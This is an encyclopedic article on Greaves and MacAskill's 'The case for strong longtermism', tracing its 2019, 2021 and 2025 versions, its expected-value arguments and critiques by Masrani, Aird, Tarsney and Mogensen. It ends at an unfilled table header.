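# Greaves and MacAskill's "The case for strong longtermism": drafts, revisions and reception

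## The Global Priorities Institute and the 2019 working paper

*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is a paper in moral philosophy about how much weight the distant future should carry in present decisions. Its thesis, strong longtermism, is that what matters most about anything we do now is its impact on the far future. "Far future" means everything after some date surprisingly distant from the decision, for example 100 years on. If the thesis is right, someone who wants to do as much good as possible should usually judge a project first by what it can be expected to do for people centuries or millions of years from now. The paper has appeared in three versions:

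- September 2019: a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at the University of Oxford.
- June 2021: a heavily rewritten working paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), *The case for strong longtermism*, with a new definition and new estimates.
- 2 September 2025: chapter 2 of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a volume that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad edited for Oxford University Press.

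### The institute and its agenda

Greaves is a professor of philosophy at Oxford who wrote on the philosophy of physics and formal epistemology before ethics became her main field. She was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute from 2017 to 2022, according to her home page. MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The institute grew out of that movement. By late 2019 it had received £2.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, and £3 million from other private donors, according to the institute's annual report. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, about a month before the paper came out as a book chapter.

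Longtermism was on the institute's agenda from the start. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) described it as "a very popular view within the EA community" and called on researchers to "rigorously state and assess" the argument for it. They were especially interested in beliefs that effective altruists widely held but nobody had defended at length, and said they would welcome rigorous criticism of such beliefs as much as defences of them. Effective altruists had therefore accepted longtermism before it was carefully argued for, and the 2019 working paper is partly an attempt to find out whether a careful argument exists.

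The next agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), made longtermism "the main focus" of the institute's own research. It was published that February and included several questions for other academics that the paper takes up in September. These were whether anyone can state the case rigorously, how far it depends on contested moral assumptions, whether there are ways to improve the far future other than preventing catastrophes, and whether the effects of ordinary philanthropy "wash out" over very long timescales. In 2018 a working group at the institute had already asked whether longtermism would survive if one left out all work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss), a question that matters a good deal for the paper's arithmetic. Longtermism was still the main focus when the agenda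 was revised in October 2020 (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020). By November 2024 the ethics of the long-term future was one of four sections in the institute's philosophy agenda.

### Bostrom, Beckstead and what the paper adds

Two earlier works had reached similar conclusions. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) started from the enormous number of happy lives that advanced technology could sustain across the reachable universe. Each year of delay in settling space loses some of those lives, but never settling it would lose far more. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians should maximise the probability that settlement eventually happens and worry much less about its speed. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued from a broader set of assumptions that the general trajectory of our descendants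 over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most.

Greaves and MacAskill say they go further in four respects. They consider more than extinction and space settlement, and argue that strong longtermism would be true even if we set aside projects that work by increasing the number of future people. They try to show that it holds on many theories of value and of choice under uncertainty, whereas Bostrom's argument was for total utilitarians, who measure an outcome's value by the total well-being in it. They extend it beyond donors comparing causes to people choosing within one cause or choosing a career. They also add a thesis about what we ought to do, which is meant to apply even to people who reject consequentialism (the view that one ought always to bring about the best outcome).

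### Two definitions and a philanthropist

The paper has two theses because "which option is best?" and "which option ought I to choose?" can have different answers. Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about value. It says that across "a wide class of decision situations", whichever option is best ex ante will also be one of the few that are best, ex ante, for the far future. Ex ante means judged by the information available at the time of choice, so losing a sensible gamble does not make it a bad choice. Deontic strong longtermism is the same claim about the option one ought to choose. In practice, one could draw up a shortlist by looking only at the far future (Greaves and MacAskill set the cut-off at 100 or even 1,000 years) and use nearer effects to break ties.

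"Wide" is vague, and the thesis was not meant to cover every choice. Greaves points out in the talk *The Case for Longtermism* that anyone can build a counterexample by offering only options with no predictable effects on the far future. A less obvious weakness is that the axiological definition is rather easy to satisfy. Suppose the best way to help people now were also the best way to help people in a million years. Strong longtermism would then be true by this definition, though nobody would need to think about the far future to choose well. The 2021 definition fixes this by adding a second condition on the size of the far-future benefits.

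Most of the argument concerns the case of Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to spend it in whatever way would most improve the world. She is "cause-neutral", open to funding work on malaria, asteroids or anything else. The case could equally involve an official in charge of public money with no fixed purpose. Greaves and MacAskill aim to show that Shivani's decision falls under the axiological thesis, and then to generalise to other decisions.

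### Why the far future might dominate

The argument begins with the number of people still to come. A typical mammalian species lasts about 500,000 years and ours has existed for about 300,000, which would leave 200,000. But humans can live in a wide range of environments and deflect asteroids. We also create new dangers for ourselves, but Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that we will destroy ourselves. They give civilisation at least a 1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years. A billion years is 10^7 centuries, so at 10 billion people per century, 10^17 people would live in that time. A 1% chance of this gives an expected 10^15 (a quadrillion) future people, 100,000 times as many as are alive now.

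This is an expected number, the average over the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. All of it comes from the 1%, so it would stand even if one were 99% sure that humanity will die out tomorrow. Greaves and MacAskill consider it conservative because it leaves out space settlement. If people settled just 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems for a billion years, each with the Earth's present population, 10^24 people would live there. The expected total could be below a quadrillion only if one gave that possibility a probability of less than one in a billion.

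The next assumption is that all consequences matter equally, whenever they happen. This rules out pure time preference, which is valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. A positive rate of pure time preference would block the argument. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that at 1% a year, all well-being after year 100 would be worth only about a third of that in the next 100 years. This figure is slightly wrong. In their model, the later well-being is worth a little over a third of the total, which is nearly three-fifths of the first century's amount. Their point still holds, and well-being after year 1,000 would be worth less than one part in 20,000 of the total.

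Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "fairly uncontroversial" and say they know of no moral philosophers who would defend any other rate. The position is more disputed among economists. They cite a survey of experts on discounting in which 38% endorsed a rate at or very near zero, and seven months earlier Greaves and colleagues had described a substantial literature "on both sides".

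With the two assumptions in place, the comparison between any two of Shivani's options is simple. Call the near future t years long and the whole future T years long. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference in expected value between the options during the near future, and ΔL the average yearly difference after it. The total difference is then

t · ΔS + (T − t) · ΔL.

Since T − t is so much larger than t, even a very small ΔL can determine which option is better. A 1% chance of a billion years is an expected ten million years, 100,000 times the near future's 100. An effect on the far future therefore needs to be only a hundred-thousandth as strong per year to match the best effect on the near future.

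"The case for strong longtermism" also gives a reason to expect that good opportunities to benefit the far future remain unfunded. Voters, companies and most donors favour quick results, so they have probably funded the best near-term projects already, and with diminishing returns, another dollar spent on near-term projects does less good. Few people have looked for projects whose benefits come mainly in the far future. If such projects exist, someone who cares equally about benefits whenever they occur should find more of the best ones still unfunded.

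### Washing out and attractor states

Whether they exist is the hard part. An effect a hundred-thousandth as strong is a low bar for any single year, but it has to last for an enormous number of years. According to the washing-out hypothesis, the expected effects of our actions fade so fast that the near future dominates after all. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill thought this the most serious objection to their view. They accept it for trivial choices, such as whether to click one's fingers. (In hindsight even a trivial act changes the far future, because it alters who meets whom and so who is later born. But nobody can foresee which way those changes go, and the argument is about what one can expect.)

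Greaves and MacAskill reply that effects need not fade if the world has attractor states, which later versions of the paper call persistent states. An attractor state is a region in the space of possible world states that the world tends not to leave for an extremely long time once it has entered. If there are at least two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither yet but will probably settle into one of them soon, then an action that shifts the odds now has an effect that lasts as long as the resulting state. The action only has to influence that transition, not events a million years later, because attractor states persist by definition. The argument then depends on the factual question of whether the world contains such transitions and whether Shivani can affect any of them.

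Human extinction is the clearest example, since the chance of our species evolving again is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny that $20 billion of asteroid defence would save 8 billion expected life-years, at $2.50 each, and they expect work on engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) to be better value. But this case depends on the absence of future people being a great loss. On person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, early extinction may not be a great loss. Someone who gives suffering extra weight, or who expects the average future life to be bad, may also doubt that survival is worth so much. Greaves and MacAskill are sympathetic to the standard view that extinction would be a great loss but call it fragile, so they look for ways to improve the future on the assumption that humanity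 survives.

Climate change might qualify because it could permanently slow growth, reduce the sustainable population or cause the loss of species. Shivani could fund the Clean Air Task Force, an advocacy group. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether the climate case has the right structure, because the main harm might be a costly but temporary period of adjustment.

World government fits better because states often change their institutions under pressure from rivals, and a world government would have no rivals. Surveillance and AI-controlled police could also remove the threat of revolt. Its founding constitution might therefore last indefinitely, along with any bias towards the countries that were powerful when it was written. Shivani could pay for research on better political decision-making, or set up a fund to be used for exerting pressure when the government is founded.

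Advanced AI offers a similar chance. Software can be copied, so a system more intelligent than humans could last indefinitely, and its goals might be impossible to change once it was running. Shivani could fund work on safe development before then. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill suggested giving to OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington.

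Advancing progress does not rely on attractor states. If every stage of development arrives a year early, everyone afterwards is slightly better off for as long as progress continues. The gain equals one extra year at the final level minus one year at today's level. It is modest if living standards level off within a few thousand years, and huge if civilisation ends up vastly larger and happier than ours. There is no gain if progress also brings the end of civilisation forward by a year.

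If Shivani cannot tell which of these projects is any good, she can pay for research to find out, or put the money in a fund with a longtermist mission and wait. These options make the argument much harder to refute, because a critic must now hold that no present action has a non-negligible chance of a lasting good effect, that none will turn up later, and that research is very unlikely to find one. The options depend on later donors acting on the research and on the fund sticking to its mission.

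### The numbers

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that a small chance of a large effect isn't automatically worth more than a sure benefit, writing that "everything depends on the numbers." Their benchmark is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets and at the time saved a life for about $3,500. Shivani, their hypothetical donor, would save about three people with her $10,000.

For world government, they suppose a 1% probability of a transition to one in the next century. They suppose further that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would raise the well-being of an average life under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance of the improvement lasting until civilisation ends. The calculation is

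10^15 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10^7,

or the equivalent of ten million lives per $1 billion. If results are proportional to spending, $10,000 buys 100 lives.

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion would cut the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.001%. With 10^15 future lives at stake, that saves an expected ten billion lives (10^15 × 0.00001), and Shivani's share is 100,000.

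A ten-to-one gap between the best far-future gain and the best near-future gain is more than enough. Suppose the best far-future gain available is 100 and the best near-future gain is 10. An option that gives up more than 10 of the far-future gain cannot make up the loss with near-future gains, so the best option overall must deliver at least 90 of the 100. It therefore belongs to the small group of options that are best for the far future, as the definition requires. This assumes that none of the options does serious harm in the near term. World government beats bednets by about 35 to one, and AI safety beats them by about 35,000 to one, so both gaps are large enough.

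Every input, though, is a supposition. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the figures are debatable and say they need only one action with a non-minuscule chance of a non-negligible lasting influence. That reply is too hasty, because a 35-to-one advantage is a small margin when the inputs are guesses. If the chance of the reform lasting is 0.003% instead of 0.1%, Shivani does about as much good by buying bednets. The AI figure is much less sensitive to such changes, since bednets would match it only if $1 billion reduced the risk by no more than about three parts in ten billion. But it relies on counting the people who would never exist, an assumption Greaves and MacAskill call fragile. So the claim that strong longtermism survives without extinction work, their first advance on Bostrom and Beckstead, depends in the 2019 paper on the weaker of the two calculations.

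Both calculations also combine tiny probabilities with vast benefits. Shivani's own $10,000 lowers the risk from AI by one part in ten billion. Whether anyone should choose that over saving three lives almost for certain is the problem of fanaticism. Fanaticism means preferring any chance of a sufficiently enormous benefit, however small the chance, to a near-certain large benefit.

### Other moral views and other decisions

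The calculations assume total utilitarianism and rank options by expected value, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion depends little on either assumption. Someone with a person-affecting view can disregard extinction and still want future lives to go better. Giving priority to the badly off need not favour today's poor over future people, even if most are richer, because some possible future people would be worse off than anyone now, for instance under a repressive world state. Someone who is risk-averse about how the world as a whole turns out has more reason to prevent catastrophe. Risk aversion favours bednets only if it concerns the difference Shivani herself makes. Greaves and MacAskill think this is a strange attitude for an altruist, and that only an extreme degree of it would reverse the ranking. Several of these replies depend on the size of the margin between the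 options, so they are only as reliable as the numbers above.

Greaves and MacAskill respond similarly to the worry about ambiguity, the sense that one's probabilities are arbitrary, by pointing out that nobody knows the long-run effects of bednets either. Greaves had made the same point in a 2016 article on cluelessness, the worry that we cannot reasonably estimate the far-future effects of what we do, even in expectation. But a reader could take this response as a reason to doubt all such estimates, including those for world government and AI.

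Greaves and MacAskill extend their argument to other decisions briefly. They say that Adam, a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research, faces much the same considerations as Shivani, which seems right. Sophie is comparing two deworming programmes. One treats more children per dollar, but the other operates in a faster-growing country where the benefits compound, so counting long-term effects may reverse their ranking. Those benefits compound over decades, however, and Greaves and MacAskill give no example to support their claim that similar points are likely to hold over millennia.

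### From best to obligatory

Shivani's aim is to do the most good, so for her the best option settles the matter. Most people think that they have a prerogative to favour their own projects and families, and that some acts are wrong even when they would do good. Greaves and MacAskill try to reach these people with the stakes-sensitivity argument, which has two premises:

- **P1.** In the decision at hand, the options that are best for the far future are enormously better overall than even the options that are best for the near future.
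- **P2.** When the stakes are very high, prerogatives and constraints tend to give way, so that one ought simply to choose whichever option is best.

It follows that one ought to prefer the options that are best for the far future.

P1 is stronger than the axiological thesis, because "enormously better" requires more than "best". Greaves and MacAskill say that the same examples arguably support it, and that a middle-class person in a rich country could do as much good as saving millions of lives by donating half their income. Whether that holds depends on the example. Someone who gave $25,000 a year for forty years would save the equivalent of ten million lives at the rate for AI, but ten thousand at the rate for world government.

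Greaves and MacAskill support P2 with the example of Britain during the Second World War, when people had to live frugally, leave their families and risk their lives. The natural explanation is that so much was at stake. Views on which stakes never matter look bad by comparison, such as Kant's notorious view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. Someone might answer that certain prerogatives are absolute, and that no one is ever required to sacrifice a child. Greaves and MacAskill can grant this, because strong longtermism mostly requires people to redirect a donation or change careers, and it is hard to believe in an absolute right not to do that.

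Greaves and MacAskill think the most plausible objection is that only some kinds of good can override a prerogative. On an anti-aggregative view, small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large benefit to one, and a longtermist project gives each possible future person only a minute chance of a benefit. Greaves and MacAskill had set this view aside when discussing value because its defenders usually mean it as a claim about duty, so they consider it here. A related objection is that our choices change who will exist. If different people are born as a result, the far-future good does not benefit anyone who would have lived anyway, and perhaps that sort of good cannot create an obligation.

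Greaves and MacAskill reply that both objections prove too much. One more soldier, voter or protester makes almost no difference to any particular person, yet people are sometimes obliged to fight, vote or march. Every climate policy changes who is later born, yet governments plainly ought to act on climate change. Defenders of either view may be able to explain these cases without abandoning their view. Greaves and MacAskill do not investigate how, and say only that any such explanation is likely to make P2 true as well.

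## How effective altruists and philosophers answered the 2019 draft

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when we evaluate actions, we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" whatever happens in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They cut this sentence less than two years later. In context, it is advice about ranking options, and an effect next year still counts if it changes what happens in the year 3000. The thesis it explains is about which option is best, and leaves open whether anyone may harm people to bring that option about.

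Vaden Masrani, who wrote a long critique of the draft in December 2020, read the sentence as a licence. On this reading, people who believe that their conduct adds nothing to existential risk may treat others however they like for the next thousand years. And since the present moves forward with us, there will always be another thousand years to ignore, so present suffering never gets its turn. (Masrani added that Greaves and MacAskill obviously wish nobody harm.)

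Michael Aird, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as MichaelA, answered the second point by arguing that "forever" is wrong, because the draft rests strong longtermism on empirical facts that may not have held in the past and may stop holding. Once humanity has died out or settled into a lasting good condition, the future becomes much harder to influence, and the case for putting it first weakens.

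The first point is harder to dismiss. If far-future effects decide the ranking, a person's suffering today has almost no weight of its own, and one defender of the draft said roughly this on the forum. The axiological thesis doesn't permit anything by itself, but according to the stakes-sensitivity argument, constraints, including rules against harming people, tend to give way when enough is at stake. The draft avoids Masrani's conclusion mostly because the cases it uses are about donations and careers.

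### Expected values without data

Masrani objected mainly to the arithmetic. The estimate that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about three lives comes from measurement, while the estimates that the same money saves 100 lives through world government, or 100,000 through AI safety, come from suppositions. Masrani thought that putting both kinds of estimate in one formula hides this difference, and that anyone willing to adjust the inputs could use the method to defund any charity, including work on existential risk. Masrani argued that if Greaves and MacAskill had assumed only ten trillion future people, Shivani could have kept funding bednets. That is true of the world-government estimate, which would fall to one life, but the AI safety estimate would still be 1,000.

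Masrani also argued that the expected size of the future is undefined, no matter how good the data is. There are infinitely many possible futures, since for every number there is one in which somebody shouts it. In an infinite row of alternating black and white balls, half seem to be black. Rearranging the same balls so that two black ones come before each white one makes it seem that two-thirds are black. Similarly, the proportion of futures in which humanity has died out depends on the order in which we list them.

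This shows that nobody can get a probability by counting infinitely many futures, but there are other ways to get one. One can divide the possibilities into two, that civilisation lasts a billion years or that it doesn't, and give each a probability. The argument would also rule out expected values for donating bednets, which Masrani doesn't doubt, because just as many futures could follow such a donation. Masrani's case for favouring the present is also flawed. The chance that tomorrow never comes is a reason to give later benefits a lower probability, which the draft already does, but it is no reason to value them less if they arrive.

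Ben Chugg, who discussed the draft with Masrani on a podcast, extended the complaint about where the numbers come from, arguing that they make strong longtermism impossible to refute. Chugg said its defenders can always change the assumed number of future generations, whereas general relativity is hard to argue with because it fits what we observe, even though plenty of possible observations would refute it. Chugg accepted that time makes no moral difference in itself, but argued that people make progress by solving problems they can see and correcting their mistakes, and that a movement that ignores short-run effects loses the means to do either.

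Elliott Thornley replied on the forum that one can deny the conclusion only by holding overconfident probabilities. Given the draft's figures, one would have to be nearly certain that AI safety work does nothing to lower the risk, and it is hard to see what could justify that. This reply works only against someone who accepts that there is some probability to assign, and Masrani denied that there is one. But Shivani still has to spend the $10,000 on something, and Masrani's advice to work on evils we can see and measure is also a bet about what will do the most good.

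Another participant thought Chugg's second worry was about how people hear the idea rather than whether it is true, since someone certain of strong longtermism could share that worry. A third pointed out that a donor who trusts economic growth and short feedback loops might conclude that bednets are also best for the long run. The 2019 definition allows that conclusion.

### Aird's reading notes

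In May 2021, a month before the rewrite, Aird posted a set of notes on the draft. Aird thought it more precise, thorough and clear about longtermism than anything else he had read, and would recommend it as one of two main philosophical papers on the subject. Most of the notes are nevertheless criticisms:

- Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument fails if we discount future well-being at any positive rate. Aird pointed out that if total well-being grows faster than the discount rate for, say, 10,000 years, the far future can still dominate.
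- They are too quick to say that population ethics makes little difference, since the case without extinction rests on the narrow margin for world government.
- They say almost nothing about fanaticism, which Aird considered one of the best reasons for doubting the view.
- They never show that the best options for the far future differ from the best options for the near future.
- Their wartime example may not show that high stakes create duties. People may simply feel bound to cooperate when their group is in conflict, and they make sacrifices for sports teams too. Many people also deny that they are obliged to vote or march.
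- A charity worker committed to deworming might find that deworming is bad for the far future. Strong longtermism would then favour the programme that fails to remove worms, which is much odder than the draft's example of choosing between two good programmes.

Aird was inclined to accept the draft's conclusion but found several steps in its argument weak. Aird's notes are one sympathetic reader's view and can't represent the whole effective altruism movement.

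### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Aird also recommended Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), which puts numbers on the washing-out hypothesis. Tarsney, then at the Global Priorities Institute, asked whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predict our influence on it shrinks. The 2020 text is the third version, from May of that year. Tarsney circulated a fourth in April 2022, and *Synthese* published the paper on 31 May 2023.

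Tarsney compares two ways a philanthropist could spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equivalent to one year in good health). The 2020 version of Tarsney's paper used cash transfers instead, at 3,000 QALYs. The other option is to reduce existential risk, which makes a civilisation more likely to exist 1,000 years from now. For this option, Tarsney counts only the benefits after that date.

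Those benefits last until something makes the first thousand years irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant average rate of r per year. The probability that none has happened by year t is then e^(−rt), which works like a discount rate. The expected value of the grant is

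p × ∫ [v_E + v_S · n(t)] · e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral runs from the thousand-year mark to the end of the period in which life is possible. Here p is the amount by which the grant raises the probability of surviving the first thousand years, v_E is the value of civilisation on Earth per year, v_S is the value per settled star per year, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. If settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, n(t) grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once they leave the Milky Way. If humanity stays on Earth, the term for stars disappears.

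Tarsney chose most of the inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. To set p, he assumed that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by just one percentage point, and that every hour contributes equally. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours out of 10^16, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He also assumed that Earth produces 6 billion QALYs a year, about as much as now, and that an average star supports 300 million people. He left r open and calculated how low it must be for the longtermist grant to be the better choice.

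| Future assumed | Break-even r per year, May 2020 | Break-even r per year, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity settles space | 0.000182 | 0.000135 |
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.00000004 | 0.000000012 |

In the final text, the expected rate of such events must be below one every 7,400 years for a spacefaring civilisation, which Tarsney finds plausible but far from obvious. For an Earth-bound civilisation, the rate must be below one every 83 million years, because 2 × 10^−14 times 6 billion is 0.00012 QALYs a year, which takes 83 million years to add up to 10,000. The chance of another intelligent species evolving may by itself push r above the Earth-bound limit.

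With space settlement, the comparison is very sensitive to r. At one event per 10,000 years, the grant is worth about three times as much as the public health programme, and at one per 100,000 years, about 33,000 times as much. Even at the lower rate, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

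The comparison with the 2019 draft depends just as much on the value of p. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would cut the risk from AI by 0.001%, which is 10^−8 per $1 million and 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. With that value, the grant comes out ahead in the Earth-bound model as long as r is below about 0.006, or one event every 170 years. Whether the future is predictable enough for longtermism thus depends heavily on how much $1 million can reduce extinction risk, which nobody has measured.

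Tarsney answers that we shouldn't pick single values when we are this uncertain. If we give space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, should it happen, give the same chance to a civilisation so stable that r is at most one in a million, the grant is worth at least 47 times the public health programme. This keeps Tarsney's other inputs unchanged and sets r at one in a thousand otherwise. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers capture the whole output of stars to run simulated minds, with 10^25 happy lives per star, raises this multiple above 100 billion.

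These victories depend on tiny probabilities. In the first, the chance that the money makes the difference and the favourable future also comes about is roughly 2 in 10^20. The probability is much less extreme for someone who thinks that $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten million, and that space settlement and great stability are likely. Tarsney knows of no agreed way to settle such disagreements. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probability of the most favourable scenarios might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney considered this overconfident but granted that the judgement is partly subjective.

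The case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind minuscule probabilities, but for anyone else it may depend on contestable facts about p and r. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but "not fatal to the longtermist thesis". This won't satisfy Masrani, because Tarsney assumes from the start that we ought to assign precise probabilities. It also supports the world-government example less strongly than work on extinction, because Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values. Later generations can undo a political reform, or make it themselves if we fail to.

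### Mogensen on the step from best to obligatory

In *Staking our future* (2019), Andreas Mogensen, also at the institute, accepted the axiological thesis but criticized the argument from it to the deontic thesis. The institute issued the piece as a working paper and lists no journal publication for it.

Mogensen first challenges the premise that constraints and prerogatives tend to give way when the stakes are high. In one example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to free him no matter how many viewers are watching. Yet the outcome may be better if the match goes on. It is better to relieve a slightly milder pain in many more people than to relieve Jones's. Repeating that step with milder harms and larger groups eventually brings us to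 the annoyance of football fans whose match is interrupted. If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough fans is better than sparing Jones. With enough viewers, the value at stake can be as large as we like, but we still ought not to choose the best outcome.

Mogensen agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that this does not defeat longtermism. Longtermist projects typically offer many people a small chance of a large benefit, and a rule that always preferred a guaranteed benefit to one person would require us to cure one patient instead of vaccinating a population and saving trillions.

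Mogensen thinks the real difficulty is the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice affects both how well future people live and who they are. Suppose Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. Most people think she ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better (assuming that blindness makes a life go less well) but argues that it may not be obligatory. Suppose Hiroko would be equally content whatever she did. If her only options were a blind child or no child, she could permissibly have the child. If they were a sighted child or no child, she could permissibly have none. It is then unclear why she must choose the sighted child over the blind one.

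This argument is not a proof, because permissions don't always chain. I may break a lunch promise to attempt a dangerous rescue, and I may play video games instead of attempting the rescue, but I may not break the promise to play video games. Mogensen claims only that those who think Hiroko must wait owe an explanation, and he finds the available ones unsatisfactory. In *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Southan (2022) replaces the two children with a mildly happy one and a gloriously happy one. This version is closer to choices about the far future, since Mogensen expects most improvements there to replace people who would have lived well with people who live even better.

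Greaves and MacAskill could answer that Hiroko's choice involves far less value than the future of humanity. Mogensen replies that if she is permitted to conceive without delay once, she is permitted to do so repeatedly, and to plan to, until the total loss is as large as we like. This step is the weakest in his argument, because someone who may refuse one small donation may not obviously refuse every donation for life, and the stakes-sensitivity argument was about exactly such accumulations.

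Mogensen explains how so much value could fail to create a duty by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason has justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength if it can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The chance to save a stranger at great risk to oneself has a lot of justifying strength but little requiring strength. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the goodness of a new happy life has only justifying strength. Parents may accept burdens, and impose some on others, to have a happy child, but nobody has to have one. Likewise, as Southan explains, working for the far future might excuse us from some duties to people alive now, but we are free not to do it, and if we decline, we have no such excuse for neglecting those people.

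The view denies that the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist can oblige us to create them, so it applies to extinction as well as to better futures. Anyone who holds it needs another explanation of why we must act on climate change, the case Greaves and MacAskill had used against this kind of objection. In Mogensen's fuller version, the fact that a life would not be worth living does have requiring strength, so we could still have a duty to prevent a lasting regime under which most people's lives were not worth living, even if we had no duty to make a good future better.

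## What changed in the 2021 version

In August 2021, the Global Priorities Institute announced the rewrite in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers* and listed four main changes: a revised definition of strong longtermism, more detail on ways to reduce existential risk, and new sections on cluelessness and fanaticism. The rewrite also dropped most of the 2019 examples and changed the premises of the argument from "best" to "obligatory", but the institute did not mention either change.

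### The new definition

In 2019 the axiological thesis covered "a wide class of decision situations". It now covers only "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and it has two clauses:

- **(i)** Every option that comes close to the best overall also comes close to the best for the far future.
- **(ii)** Every such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

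Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a status quo in which the money is wasted, and they measure closeness as a share of the largest benefit available. Clause (i) keeps the old idea of shortlisting options by looking only at the far future, but the wording is milder than in the sentence Masrani attacked. They add that near-future benefits are much smaller than the benefits available later, but not small in absolute terms.

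Clause (ii) closes the loophole in the 2019 definition. If bednets were also best for the far future, the thesis would now hold only if they did most of their good after the first century. Greaves and MacAskill don't rule out bednets being best for both the near and far future, but they think it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence".

Greaves and MacAskill defend the thesis for three decisions: how a society should spend money when any cause is open to it, how an individual should do the same, and which career to choose. This is probably not much narrower than before. Jack, a forum user who compared the two texts in *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, suspected that only the wording had changed, because the earlier version's "wide" was so vague. The new version did drop one example, in which Sophie chooses between deworming programmes. A sceptic could also object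 to the new phrase "most important", because Greaves and MacAskill say in their conclusion that these decisions are among the most important precisely because they let us influence the far future, and the sceptic need not accept that as the measure of importance. Their better reason is that the same decisions also matter a great deal to people alive now.

Greaves and MacAskill call it "possible, but far from obvious" that the thesis extends to decisions such as whether to have a child. David Thorstad took up this question of scope separately. They also limit the thesis to the present, and write that they "aren't sure" strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects.

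### The benefit ratio

To establish the two clauses, Greaves and MacAskill argue for a condition they call the benefit ratio. It holds when the best far-future benefits available without net near-future harm are many times greater than the best near-future benefits available at all.

Suppose the best near-future benefit is 1 unit and the ratio is 100. Some option then brings at least 100 units in the far future without doing net harm before that, so the best option overall is worth at least 100. If "near-best" means 90% of the maximum, every near-best option is worth at least 90. No more than 1 of those units can come from the near future, because no option offers more than 1. At least 89 must come from the far future, so the option's far-future benefits are at least 89 times its near-future ones. For a ratio of n and a permitted shortfall of ε, the multiple is at least

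(1 − ε)n − 1.

That proves clause (ii). The same figures show that a near-best option secures at least 89% of the best far-future benefit, as clause (i) requires, but only if we exclude every option that does net harm in the near future. For example, an option that does 1,000 units of good in the far future and 950 units of harm now is worth only 50 overall, so adding it doesn't change which options are near-best. But those options would then secure only about a tenth of the best far-future benefit. Greaves and MacAskill consider the restriction harmless here, which seems right for a choice between charities but less obviously right for a society that could impose heavy harms on its present members.

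### Fewer examples and a larger future

The proof leaves open whether the ratio is large. On that question, Greaves and MacAskill now rely on fewer projects, those concerning asteroids, pandemics and AI. They have dropped advancing progress, and they no longer present climate change as a way to improve the far future, using it only as an example in the argument about duty. World government, which came out about 35 times better than bednets in the 2019 version, now appears only in a footnote about the risk of a totalitarian world government.

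In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill worked with 10^15 expected future people. In the 2021 version they say that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, a billion times as many. They start from scenarios by Toby Newberry, who wrote a technical report on the question for the institute. If ten billion people live on Earth each century for a million years, there will be 10^14 lives. Settling the Solar System would make 10^27 lives possible, and settling the Milky Way 10^36, or 10^45 if digital minds are possible. The average depends mostly on the largest scenario with any appreciable probability. For example, a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives by itself.

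Greaves and MacAskill sympathise with readers who distrust a case built on tiny chances of speculative futures, so they repeat each calculation with two lower estimates of the number of future lives. The first, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything larger. The second, 10^14, excludes space settlement and digital minds.

### Lives per $100

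Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table compares this with the far-future projects.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
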